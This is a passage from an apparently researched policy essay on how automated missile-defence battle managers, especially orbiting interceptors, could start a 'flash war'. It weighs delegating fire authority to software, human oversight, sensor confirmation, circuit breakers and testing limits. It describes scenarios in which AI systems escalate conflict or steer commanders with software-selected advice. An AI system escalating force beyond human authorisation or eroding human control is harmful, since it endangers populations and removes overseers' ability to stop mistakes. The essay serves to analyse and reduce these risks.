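A flash war is fighting that automated systems start and escalate faster than people can intervene. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre argues that competition could push armed forces towards this danger even if they prefer to keep people in control. He cites Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who asked how the United States should respond if its competitors' machines made faster but worse decisions. Altmann and Sauer quote Work as saying in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal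 authority only for "things that go faster than human reaction time". Missile defence already falls within that exception. Work conceded that a less cautious competitor might force the United States to reconsider this limit.

A faster opponent is most dangerous when its first move does damage that the other side cannot recover from. A navy that can lose a few drones and respond an hour later has little reason to let software answer in half a second. The owner of a defence that might not survive the first three minutes has a much better reason. Competition for speed should therefore be hardest to resist between two vulnerable defences.

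Altmann and Sauer also argue that neither side can test in advance how the two systems will interact. They compare this to an incident on Amazon in April 2011, when two sellers' pricing programs raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out that one program set its price at about 1.27 times the other seller's, while the other set its price at 0.998 times the first's. Each rule was harmless by itself, but together they raised both prices by about 27 per cent each round until one of the sellers noticed.

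Software can also fail in situations that its designers did not think to test. Horowitz and colleagues give the example of eight American F-22 fighters that lost their navigation and some of their communications when they crossed the International Date Line in 2007. An opponent's software is secret, so it could well create situations that nobody has tested.

Scharre adds that people can follow vague orders. A commander can tell an officer to use force in self-defence but not to start a war, and trust the officer to judge what that means when a situation arises. A battle manager needs exact conditions for firing, which someone has to write in advance.

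A government can limit the danger without knowing anything about the other side's software. If its own system never fires at the opponent's defence, whatever its sensors report, the chain of automated attacks ends there. But the government must then accept that it might lose its defence without fighting back. Altmann and Sauer's argument therefore holds only for governments that want their software to return fire, since they cannot know beforehand how far the fighting will go.

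Putting a person in charge may not solve the problem either. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* describes a scenario in which an AI system reports that Chinese paratroopers are on their way to Taiwan and proposes several responses. With only minutes to decide and no way to check the report, commanders might rely entirely on the system. The essay concludes that human involvement could merely delay escalation, or make it worse by adding confusion.

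Watson's *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality* describes a similar crisis in the western Pacific. Software detects unusual ship movements, repositions missile defences and draws up options for a preemptive attack. Within minutes, political leaders receive a recommendation with confidence scores, although it is still unclear who is responsible for the movements. People formally make the decision, but they rely on information that software has selected. Both scenarios are invented and aren't evidence of what armed forces have deployed, but they show a real weakness in relying on human approval.

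### Reasons to expect restraint

Most of today's missile defences have nothing to shoot at until an opponent fires, however alarming its behaviour. This is one reason to doubt that they could produce a preemptive exchange. The argument is strong for ships and ground batteries, because their interceptors mostly cannot reach the other side's defences. It is weaker in orbit, where an interceptor built to hit missiles could also hit a satellite, and a rule allowing return fire could direct it to do so.

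The authority to strike also rests with different people. Horowitz (2026) objects that many frightening scenarios require governments to act against their own interests. Leaders want to control escalation themselves, and armed forces test their systems thoroughly and distrust weapons that might not work. For example, when the US Air Force was developing its B-21 bomber, the general in charge of its nuclear bombers wanted people on board because the aircraft would carry nuclear weapons. Horowitz admits that Russia's plan for an uncrewed nuclear torpedo is a large exception.

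Separate authority protects well against software starting a nuclear war by itself, but less well against leaders acting on bad advice, as in Watson's scenario. It gives little protection against an attack on satellites, because nuclear powers' promises about human control do not cover conventional weapons in orbit.

The time weapons take to arrive can matter more than the time it takes to decide. Suppose a person needs 30 seconds to check an alarm. That is less than 2 per cent of an intercontinental missile's half-hour flight, but about 18 per cent of an interceptor's flight to a platform 1,000 kilometres away. A ship would get less than 30 seconds' warning of the fast sea-skimming missile described earlier.

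A nuclear power whose forces can survive an attack gains almost nothing by responding to intercontinental missiles at machine speed, and by waiting it can collect reports from more sensors. This reasoning doesn't apply to lasers, cyberattacks and drones at close range, where deciding how to respond can take longer than the attack. A fast fight could also lead to a slower and more serious one, because a government that had just lost its warning satellites might expect missiles next.

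Automation can also give leaders more time to think before they respond. Horowitz (2026) suggests that software could recognise a missile launch sooner. Leaders gain this time only if the software warns them and does not fire on its own.

In its 1985 study, the Office of Technology Assessment gave arguments for and against automatic command. A malfunction, or a situation the system wasn't programmed for, might set off "a fatal chain of action and reaction" between the two countries' strategic forces. But automation might also be stabilising, because it forces planners to think in advance about what could happen and how they would want to respond. Leaders without automation would also have hardly any time, so they too should prepare their responses beforehand. The office added that planners could program the system for only a limited number of situations.

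Rules written calmly in advance are probably better than decisions improvised in a panic. But a government can write such rules and still have a person judge whether they fit the situation, whereas software applies them whether they fit or not. Two secret systems are also likely to create situations that neither side's planners have imagined.

The last argument is that a working defence can remove the pressure to launch on warning. Leaders who expect their missiles to survive an attack can wait for better information. The Office of Technology Assessment agreed that defending missile silos could help in this way, but pointed out that the attacker might have a defence too.

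Suppose a country has 1,000 missiles in silos, each with one warhead. An attacker aims two warheads at every silo and destroys 80 per cent of the missiles, leaving 200 to retaliate. Now suppose each side has a defence that can stop 300 warheads. The victim protects 150 silos by stopping both warheads aimed at each, and a fifth of the other 850 missiles also survive, so 320 missiles can retaliate. But the attacker's defence stops 300 of their warheads, so only 20 arrive, compared with 200 when neither side had a defence.

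| Defences | Missiles that survive the attack | Warheads that arrive in retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 200 |
| Both sides can defend any target | 320 | 20 |
| Both sides can defend only their silos | 320 | 320 |

The last row shows the exception the office identified. If the attacker's defence can protect only its own silos, which are now empty, the victim will aim at other targets and all 320 warheads will arrive. Defences limited to silos therefore make a first strike less attractive and give leaders a good reason to wait. An orbiting defence is not limited to protecting silos, because it attacks missiles soon after launch, before anyone can be sure where they are going.

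If an enemy could quickly destroy an orbiting defence, the battle manager might have only minutes to save it, even if the defence gave the president longer to decide whether to launch missiles. The claim that defence calms a crisis is therefore convincing for well-protected defences of silos, but much less so for vulnerable defences in orbit.

### Delegation during a crisis

Two systems that are safe in peacetime can become dangerous if people hand more control to software during a crisis. The Soviet Perimeter system and the plans for Golden Dome both provide for such a handover.

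A simple calculation suggests why a government might remove the human check even if it thought an attack unlikely. Let q be the chance that the other side will attack during the crisis, and G the extra loss if the check delays the response to a real attack. Let f be the chance of a false alarm that a person would have caught, and L the loss from acting on it. Removing the check reduces the expected loss by qG and increases it by (1 − q)fL, so the government does better without the check when q > fL/(G + fL).

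In the earlier example of a 13-day crisis, each side had about a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm. The table uses that figure for f, with illustrative losses on the same scale as before.

| Extra loss from a late response (G) | Loss from acting on a false alarm (L) | Delegate if the chance of attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 4% |
| 20 | 100 | 9% |
| 2 | 40 | 29% |
| 2 | 100 | 50% |

With a vulnerable defence, the threshold for delegating is far below the 33 and 75 per cent thresholds for attacking in the earlier examples. Delegation seems to risk little because it does harm only if a false alarm occurs. A government that would never order a preemptive strike might therefore still give software permission to carry one out.

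The first government's choice can also change the second's. Suppose each does better to delegate once it puts the chance of being attacked above 4 per cent. The second puts it at 3 per cent, so it keeps a person in control. If the first delegates, a false alarm on its side could now lead to an attack, which raises the second's estimate by about 2 percentage points, to 5 per cent. The second then does better to delegate too, even though neither government has become more hostile and no sensor has registered anything.

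Horowitz (2026) argues that the more confident states are in their ability to retaliate, the less likely they are to use AI in ways that risk escalation at machine speed. In the calculation, that confidence means a small G. If responding late leads to a loss of only 2, the government should keep a person in control unless it thinks an attack quite likely. This is a good reason for optimism about states with secure nuclear forces, but only in decisions about those forces, because the same state could have a large G for its satellites.

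Leaders might also underestimate f if, as Horowitz and colleagues warn, a system's good performance in peacetime gives them false confidence. If a government believed that the chance of a false alarm was 0.2 per cent when it was really 2 per cent, the threshold in the table's first row would fall from 4 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

People would be most tempted to delegate control to automated systems during a crisis, when the two sides' systems were most tightly coupled. For the same reasons, a government is less likely to restore human control before the danger has passed.

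Switching a missile defence from human to automated control may require only a software change, so the other side might not detect it. A cautious rival would have to consider that the switch had already happened, and might therefore automate its own defence even if the first government had kept a person in control.

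## What would keep two such systems from striking first?

A government can choose the rules in its own battle manager but not in its rival's, so the most dependable safeguards are those that work even if only one side adopts them. Limits on what the software may shoot at are one such safeguard. Pauses in the fighting, agreed distances in orbit and launch notices need some cooperation from the other side, and nuclear powers were cooperating little with each other in 2026.

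### Limits on what software may shoot at

The simplest rule would let software fire only at objects flying towards the territory it defends. People would have to order any attack on the other side's satellites, launchers or sensors. A false alarm could still lead the software to waste interceptors or destroy a peaceful rocket, but not to attack the rival's defence.

The rule is hard to apply in the boost phase because nobody can be sure at first where a rising missile is going. Waiting 30 seconds to find out would more than double the number of orbiting interceptors needed against solid-fuelled missiles. To avoid buying the extra interceptors, a government might treat any missile rising from certain areas as a threat, and the rule would then prevent fewer mistakes.

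A strict version would also leave the defence's own satellites exposed, so software could be allowed to shoot at interceptors approaching them. This would not threaten the other side's defence, and in the earlier duel it left the victim with more than twice as many interceptors as doing nothing did.

Designers could enforce the rule in hardware. Leveson credits the safety record of nuclear bombs to simple mechanical systems and three principles: isolation, incompatibility and inoperability. Broadly, stray energy cannot reach the firing parts, no ordinary signal can operate them, and damage disables them. Designers could similarly lock an interceptor's ability to home in on satellites until the interceptor received a code that the battle manager did not hold. The lock would guard against the owner's errors but do little to reassure a rival, who could see only a weapon capable of hitting satellites.

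### Raising and lowering the level of automation

The decision to switch on automatic fire should be protected at least as carefully as the decision to fire. A government could require two senior officers in different commands to raise the level of automation, but let any duty officer lower it. It could also make automatic fire lapse after a few hours unless the senior officers renewed it. These rules would slow the switch to automatic fire, which might be fatal in a surprise attack, and an enemy might time its attack for the moment of renewal.

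Someone also has to decide what the satellites do when they lose contact with the people in charge. If they revert to human control, an enemy can disarm them by jamming the link, but if they stay on automatic, jamming leaves nobody able to stop a mistake. A reasonable compromise would be to let satellites that are cut off shoot only at missiles and incoming interceptors.

An order to lower the level of automation can also go wrong in transmission. Leveson describes a 2005 safety analysis of the American missile defence system, done shortly before deployment, and uses an invented system to illustrate the kinds of faults it found. In one example, the fire control computer sends a command to enable a launcher, then identifies the target as friendly and sends a command to disable it. The two commands travel on different channels. If the enable command is delayed, it can arrive after the disable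 command and leave the launcher enabled.

In another example, the operators have turned off every option for marking old tracks as inactive. If someone then mistakenly gives permission to fire, every part of the system works as its designers intended, and the computer immediately enables the launcher even though there is nothing to shoot at.

Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, discuss "brittle" automation, which quietly compensates for a growing problem until it suddenly fails. They recommend that software warn its operators early and reduce its own level of automation as conditions worsen. A battle manager that had lost half its sensors would need its operators' approval before firing. But an enemy could damage the sensors to slow the defence down, so the defender would be tempted to turn this feature off in wartime.

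### Slowing the exchange

Requiring independent sensors to agree is one of the easiest ways to prevent false alarms. The warning system in the earlier example produced a false alarm about every two years. If the software also needed confirmation from a second system with the same error rate, and the two systems' errors were completely independent, both would give false alarms at the same time about once in 190,000 years.

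If one false alarm in a hundred has a cause that affects both systems, such as a fault in shared software, both would report the same false attack about once in 190 years. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from shared causes, so adding a third sensor of the same type would help much less than replacing one of the two with a different design.

Requiring two sensors to confirm an attack before the defence fires makes it miss more attacks. If each sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks, both detect only about 98 per cent, so the defence misses about twice as many. It also has to wait for the slower sensor, and an attacker can stop it from firing by blinding either one. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021), a US Naval Postgraduate School study, lists a related hazard in which two AI systems disagree and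 the software chooses the wrong action, letting a threat through.

A limit on automatic shots would contain the damage if other safeguards failed. Suppose software may fire only ten interceptors before a person has to authorise more. If a fault sent all ten at the rival's platforms, they would destroy seven platforms on average, leaving the rival with 930 of its 1,000 interceptors. The rival would then have enough left to wait and ask what had happened.

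The same ten interceptors could deal with about five missiles, at two per missile, but not with a large attack. An enemy who knew the limit could use them up with decoys. The satellites would also need to share a count of shots fired, because 100 satellites each allowed one shot could fire 100 in total. A shared count is difficult to keep when the interceptors are designed to fight without a central computer.

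A government can also make its system slower to raise its alert level than to lower it. For example, the system might go up one step only when two new warning signs have lasted ten minutes, and come down as soon as either disappears. The ten-minute wait gives people time to find an error, but cannot by itself stop an alert from growing. Requiring two signs instead of one roughly halves the side's loop gain, which may be enough to stop the growth and calm both systems.

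The cautious side will be less prepared if the attack is real, and an opponent who learns its thresholds can stay just below them. Leaders may also tighten the thresholds for show. In a scenario from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), governments encode tougher red lines in their drones during negotiations. One violation then triggers an automated response that crosses another red line, and the responses escalate into a global war.

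### Why a one-sided pause is costly

After the crash of 1987, the New York Stock Exchange introduced circuit breakers, which halt all trading when prices move too quickly. Regulators added breakers for individual shares after the Flash Crash of 2010. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes a similar mechanism for war, under a treaty that would require all military AI systems to measure escalation by signs such as the number of combatants, fronts and types of weapon. If escalation rose too fast, the systems would pause or scale back offensive action but continue surveillance so that commanders could see what was happening.

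Nobody could force two hostile states to pause. In the duel example, each side still has roughly 100 orbiting platforms after one mistaken shot, with ten interceptors on each. A side that does not pause fires 300 interceptors, three at each enemy platform, and each interceptor has a 0.7 chance of destroying its target.

| What happens after the mistaken shot | Interceptors A has left | Interceptors B has left |
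|---|---|---|
| Both sides pause | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Neither side pauses | 19 | 19 |
| Only A pauses | 27 | 700 |
| Only A pauses, but it still shoots at incoming interceptors | 345 | 700 |

If B attacks, A loses nearly all its interceptors whether or not it pauses. But if A pauses, B keeps 700 interceptors that it could use against A's missiles, compared with 19 if A returns fire. A government that doubts its rival will pause therefore has a strong reason to disconnect its own circuit breaker.

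The last row suggests a better design, a pause that stops attacks on platforms but leaves self-defence running. The figure of 345 is generous, because it is based on the assumption that an interceptor in flight is as easy to hit as a satellite. Even so, the disadvantage of such a pause might be small enough for one side to adopt it alone.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law acknowledges that circuit breakers could favour an aggressor who avoided triggering them. It would accept some tactical defeats to keep a skirmish from becoming a war. That trade-off is reasonable on land, where an army may be able to retake what it lost, but less attractive to a state that could lose its whole missile defence in three minutes.

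The center also cites the success of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as a precedent. That organisation's inspectors can count and measure chemical stocks, but a state could remove a circuit breaker from its software soon after an inspection.

### Making a first strike less rewarding

A state can reduce the temptation to strike first by putting one interceptor on each satellite, as in Brilliant Pebbles. This works even if the rival does nothing similar, but each interceptor then needs its own power, communications and sensors. A treaty could require both sides to use this design. START II, signed in 1993, would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads for a similar reason, though it never entered into force.

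Nuclear forces that can survive an attack also make a rival's first strike less useful. In the earlier example with defences on both sides, only 20 warheads arrived in retaliation. Another 200 on submarines at sea would raise that to 220. The attacker would probably respond with a larger defence, which the victim could answer with more warheads. No treaty restrains this competition between the United States and Russia, whose last binding limits on deployed strategic weapons ended on 5 February 2026 (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*).

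Keeping opposing platforms far apart in orbit would give people time to decide how to respond. Suppose a person needs 30 seconds to assess an approaching interceptor, and the defence needs another minute to stop it. If the interceptor travels at 6 kilometres a second, the enemy's platforms would have to stay at least 540 kilometres away. About 650 circles of that radius have the same total area as the whole sphere of orbits at an altitude of 500 kilometres. Keep-out zones of this size for a defence of 1,900 single-interceptor satellites would need almost three times that area, so the two sensible ideas of large keep-out zones and many small platforms are incompatible.

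A ban on following the other side's satellites would be more practical than a ban on coming near them. Two states could agree, for example, that neither would keep a satellite within 100 kilometres of the other's for more than an hour. Satellites in crossing orbits pass through that range within a few minutes, whereas a space mine has to stay close to its target. The agreement would have to rule out automatic fire at violators, or it would create a new way for a war to start. It would also have to be mutual, since the Office of Technology Assessment did not expect either superpower to let the other control space alone.

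The office's most ambitious suggestion was that the two sides could define "precisely balanced deployments" and rules to keep both defences survivable, then write them into verifiable agreements. It was discussing beam weapons, but the same reasoning applies to interceptors. Equal numbers would not be enough, because in the duel example the side that fires first comes out ahead even though the two defences are equal. An agreement would have to limit how many interceptors each satellite carried and how many platforms could gather within range of the other side's.

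Inspectors could count satellites with telescopes and radars, but to count interceptors they would probably have to look inside the satellites before launch, and even then they could not verify the firing rules. The office was uncertain whether such an agreement was technically or politically feasible. The Deep Cuts Commission's *New START's Expiration and the Need for Continued Nuclear Restraint* calls for new American and Russian talks that would include missile defences. China is the other country known to be testing orbiting interceptors, so an agreement without it would leave out the most likely opponent of Golden Dome's satellites.

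### Launch notices

Advance notice of a launch helps the other side recognise a harmless rocket. Under the Hague Code of Conduct, 145 states share information about their coming launches, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026). The code sets no deadline for giving notice, and China does not belong to it. The United States and Russia still notify each other under a 1988 agreement. Russia and China have a separate arrangement, as do India and Pakistan.

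In July 2026, China tested a submarine-launched missile over the Pacific. The US State Department complained that China had given only a few hours' notice and too few details. The following month, in an appeal published by Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, 41 governments asked all countries to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile tests and space launches, including the type of rocket, the launch area, the planned time and the direction. China's ambassador dismissed the appeal as political. Russia's foreign ministry called it untenable, according to RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026).

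A battle manager could use these details to avoid firing at a rocket that matched a notice. The exemption would have to cover only one rocket on the stated path, so that an attacker could not use an announced test as cover. Exempting even one rocket is a risk for a defence meant to stop a single missile aimed at a country's leaders. The notice must also reach the software in time. Norway's 1995 notice probably never reached the Russian radar crew. The appeal also does not cover weapons fired from satellites, so it would not have required notice of China's interceptor test in October.

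### Hotlines and shared warning

Washington and Moscow used their hotline dozens of times during the Cold War, as Freeman and McFarland (2026) recount in *Seatbelts for Speeders*. The United States has had much less success reaching China in a crisis. After American and Chinese military aircraft collided in 2001, China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the US ambassador's call. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

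Freeman and McFarland explain that Chinese leaders see hotlines as encouraging risky American behaviour, much as seatbelts might encourage speeding. Chinese officials also cannot speak for their government until the top leadership has agreed on a response, which may take days. But in 2020, when China thought an American attack might be imminent, a call from General Mark Milley reassured his Chinese counterpart. China may therefore be most willing to talk when it fears an attack, which is when a call would matter most.

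A telephone call is unlikely to stop an exchange that lasts three minutes. A hotline is more useful beforehand, when governments are deciding whether to automate, and afterwards, when the loser has to judge whether missiles will follow. Freeman and McFarland favour a text-based line, an idea they credit to the risk expert Christian Ruhl. It would let a junior official acknowledge a message without committing the government to a reply. Two battle managers could also exchange short automatic messages, such as a report that a launch was accidental. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that states should agree on such protocols before they deploy autonomous weapons. But an attacker could falsely report an accident, so the software could safely delay a counter-attack in response but not stop defending itself.

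The United States has recently taken steps to improve communication with China and Russia, but none is known to cover automated missile defences. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, writes that the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to the American account of a September 2026 summit. The passage she quotes from the Chinese account mentions only continued dialogue, and the plan includes no means of enforcement or verification. The two countries' armed forces also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication, according to Sputnik's *Chinese, US Military to Sign Memorandum on Strengthening Contacts in Crisis* (2026), and officers met in Washington in early November to discuss further channels. The Washington Examiner reported that the United States and Russia agreed in February to restart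 military communications.

Shared warning data would let each side check an alarm against the other's sensors. Russian officers sat beside Americans in a temporary warning centre in Colorado at the end of 1999, when both countries feared that computers would fail when the year changed to 2000. In 2000 the two governments agreed to build a permanent joint centre in Moscow, but they never opened it. Shared data can reveal how good a country's sensors are. A state planning an attack could also falsify the data it shares, so sharing is most useful for exposing errors.

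### What testing can and cannot establish

All the technical safeguards depend on software working as intended in a battle nobody has fought. The Office of Technology Assessment cited a calculation by the computer scientist John Shore to show why engineers cannot test every case. Checking every sum an eight-digit calculator can add, at one a second, would take about 1.3 billion years. A modern computer could check them far faster, but a battle has vastly more possible situations than there are sums on the calculator.

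Engineers therefore test a sample. To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 battles, they would need about 3,000 realistic trials without a failure. Tests of Safeguard, an earlier American missile defence, used one or two missiles at a time. Simulations can provide enough trials, but the office warned that proving a simulator accurate may be as hard as proving the software correct.

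Safeguards can introduce faults. On the space shuttle, four identical computers voted on critical calculations, and a fifth ran a different program as a backup. The backup once failed to synchronise with the others 20 minutes before a planned launch, which delayed the flight by a day. The extra checks proposed for a battle manager would add similar complexity.

The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization replied that adequate testing would be possible, and that the United States had deployed Minuteman missiles and Aegis without testing either system completely. This answer is reasonable for a system that has to work well enough to deter an attack, but less convincing for one that must never attack by mistake, because a single failure could start a war.

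Leveson argues that testing components one by one misses accidents caused by their interactions. In one case, a Navy pilot tried to fire a dummy missile at the aircraft in front, as planned. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software instead fired a live missile from a better position. The software worked as designed, but apparently nobody involved in the test knew about this feature. Leveson's method looks for such problems by mapping how every part of a system controls the others. With two opposing battle managers, each side would keep its half of that map secret from the other. Leveson would also keep AI out of nuclear command systems altogether, because she thinks nobody can give adequate assurance of its behaviour.

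Each side should test its system against simulated guesses at the other's software, because even a crude guess might expose a dangerous spiral. Passing those tests, however, would show only that the system was safe against the versions simulated. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) proposes an international consortium to set validation standards and coordinate audits. In principle, such a body could run two rivals' battle-management software against each other in a simulator. But both states would have good reason to submit a less aggressive version than the one in service, and neither would want the other to learn its firing rules.

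People would then have to catch what testing missed. Cowen and Williams warn that operators tend to trust automated results and disregard contrary evidence, especially after long, uneventful periods. The crew of an orbiting defence might spend years in those conditions. Except when there is almost no time, as in the boost phase, Cowen and Williams prefer systems that need the operator's consent to ones where the operator steps in only when something looks wrong.

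They also recommend regular practice with simulated emergencies. This is good advice, but practice carries its own risk, since simulated data caused the false alarm of November 1979. The 2005 safety analysis also found that for a brief moment after a launcher switched from simulated to live interceptors, it could still receive a command meant for a test.

Cruz and colleagues worried about the opposite error, in which operators distrust sound advice and let a real missile through. They also warned that an AI system might have learned from faulty or outdated data, in which case distrust would be justified. To learn when to believe software, an operator needs to see it both succeed and fail, but a missile defence might never be used in a real battle.
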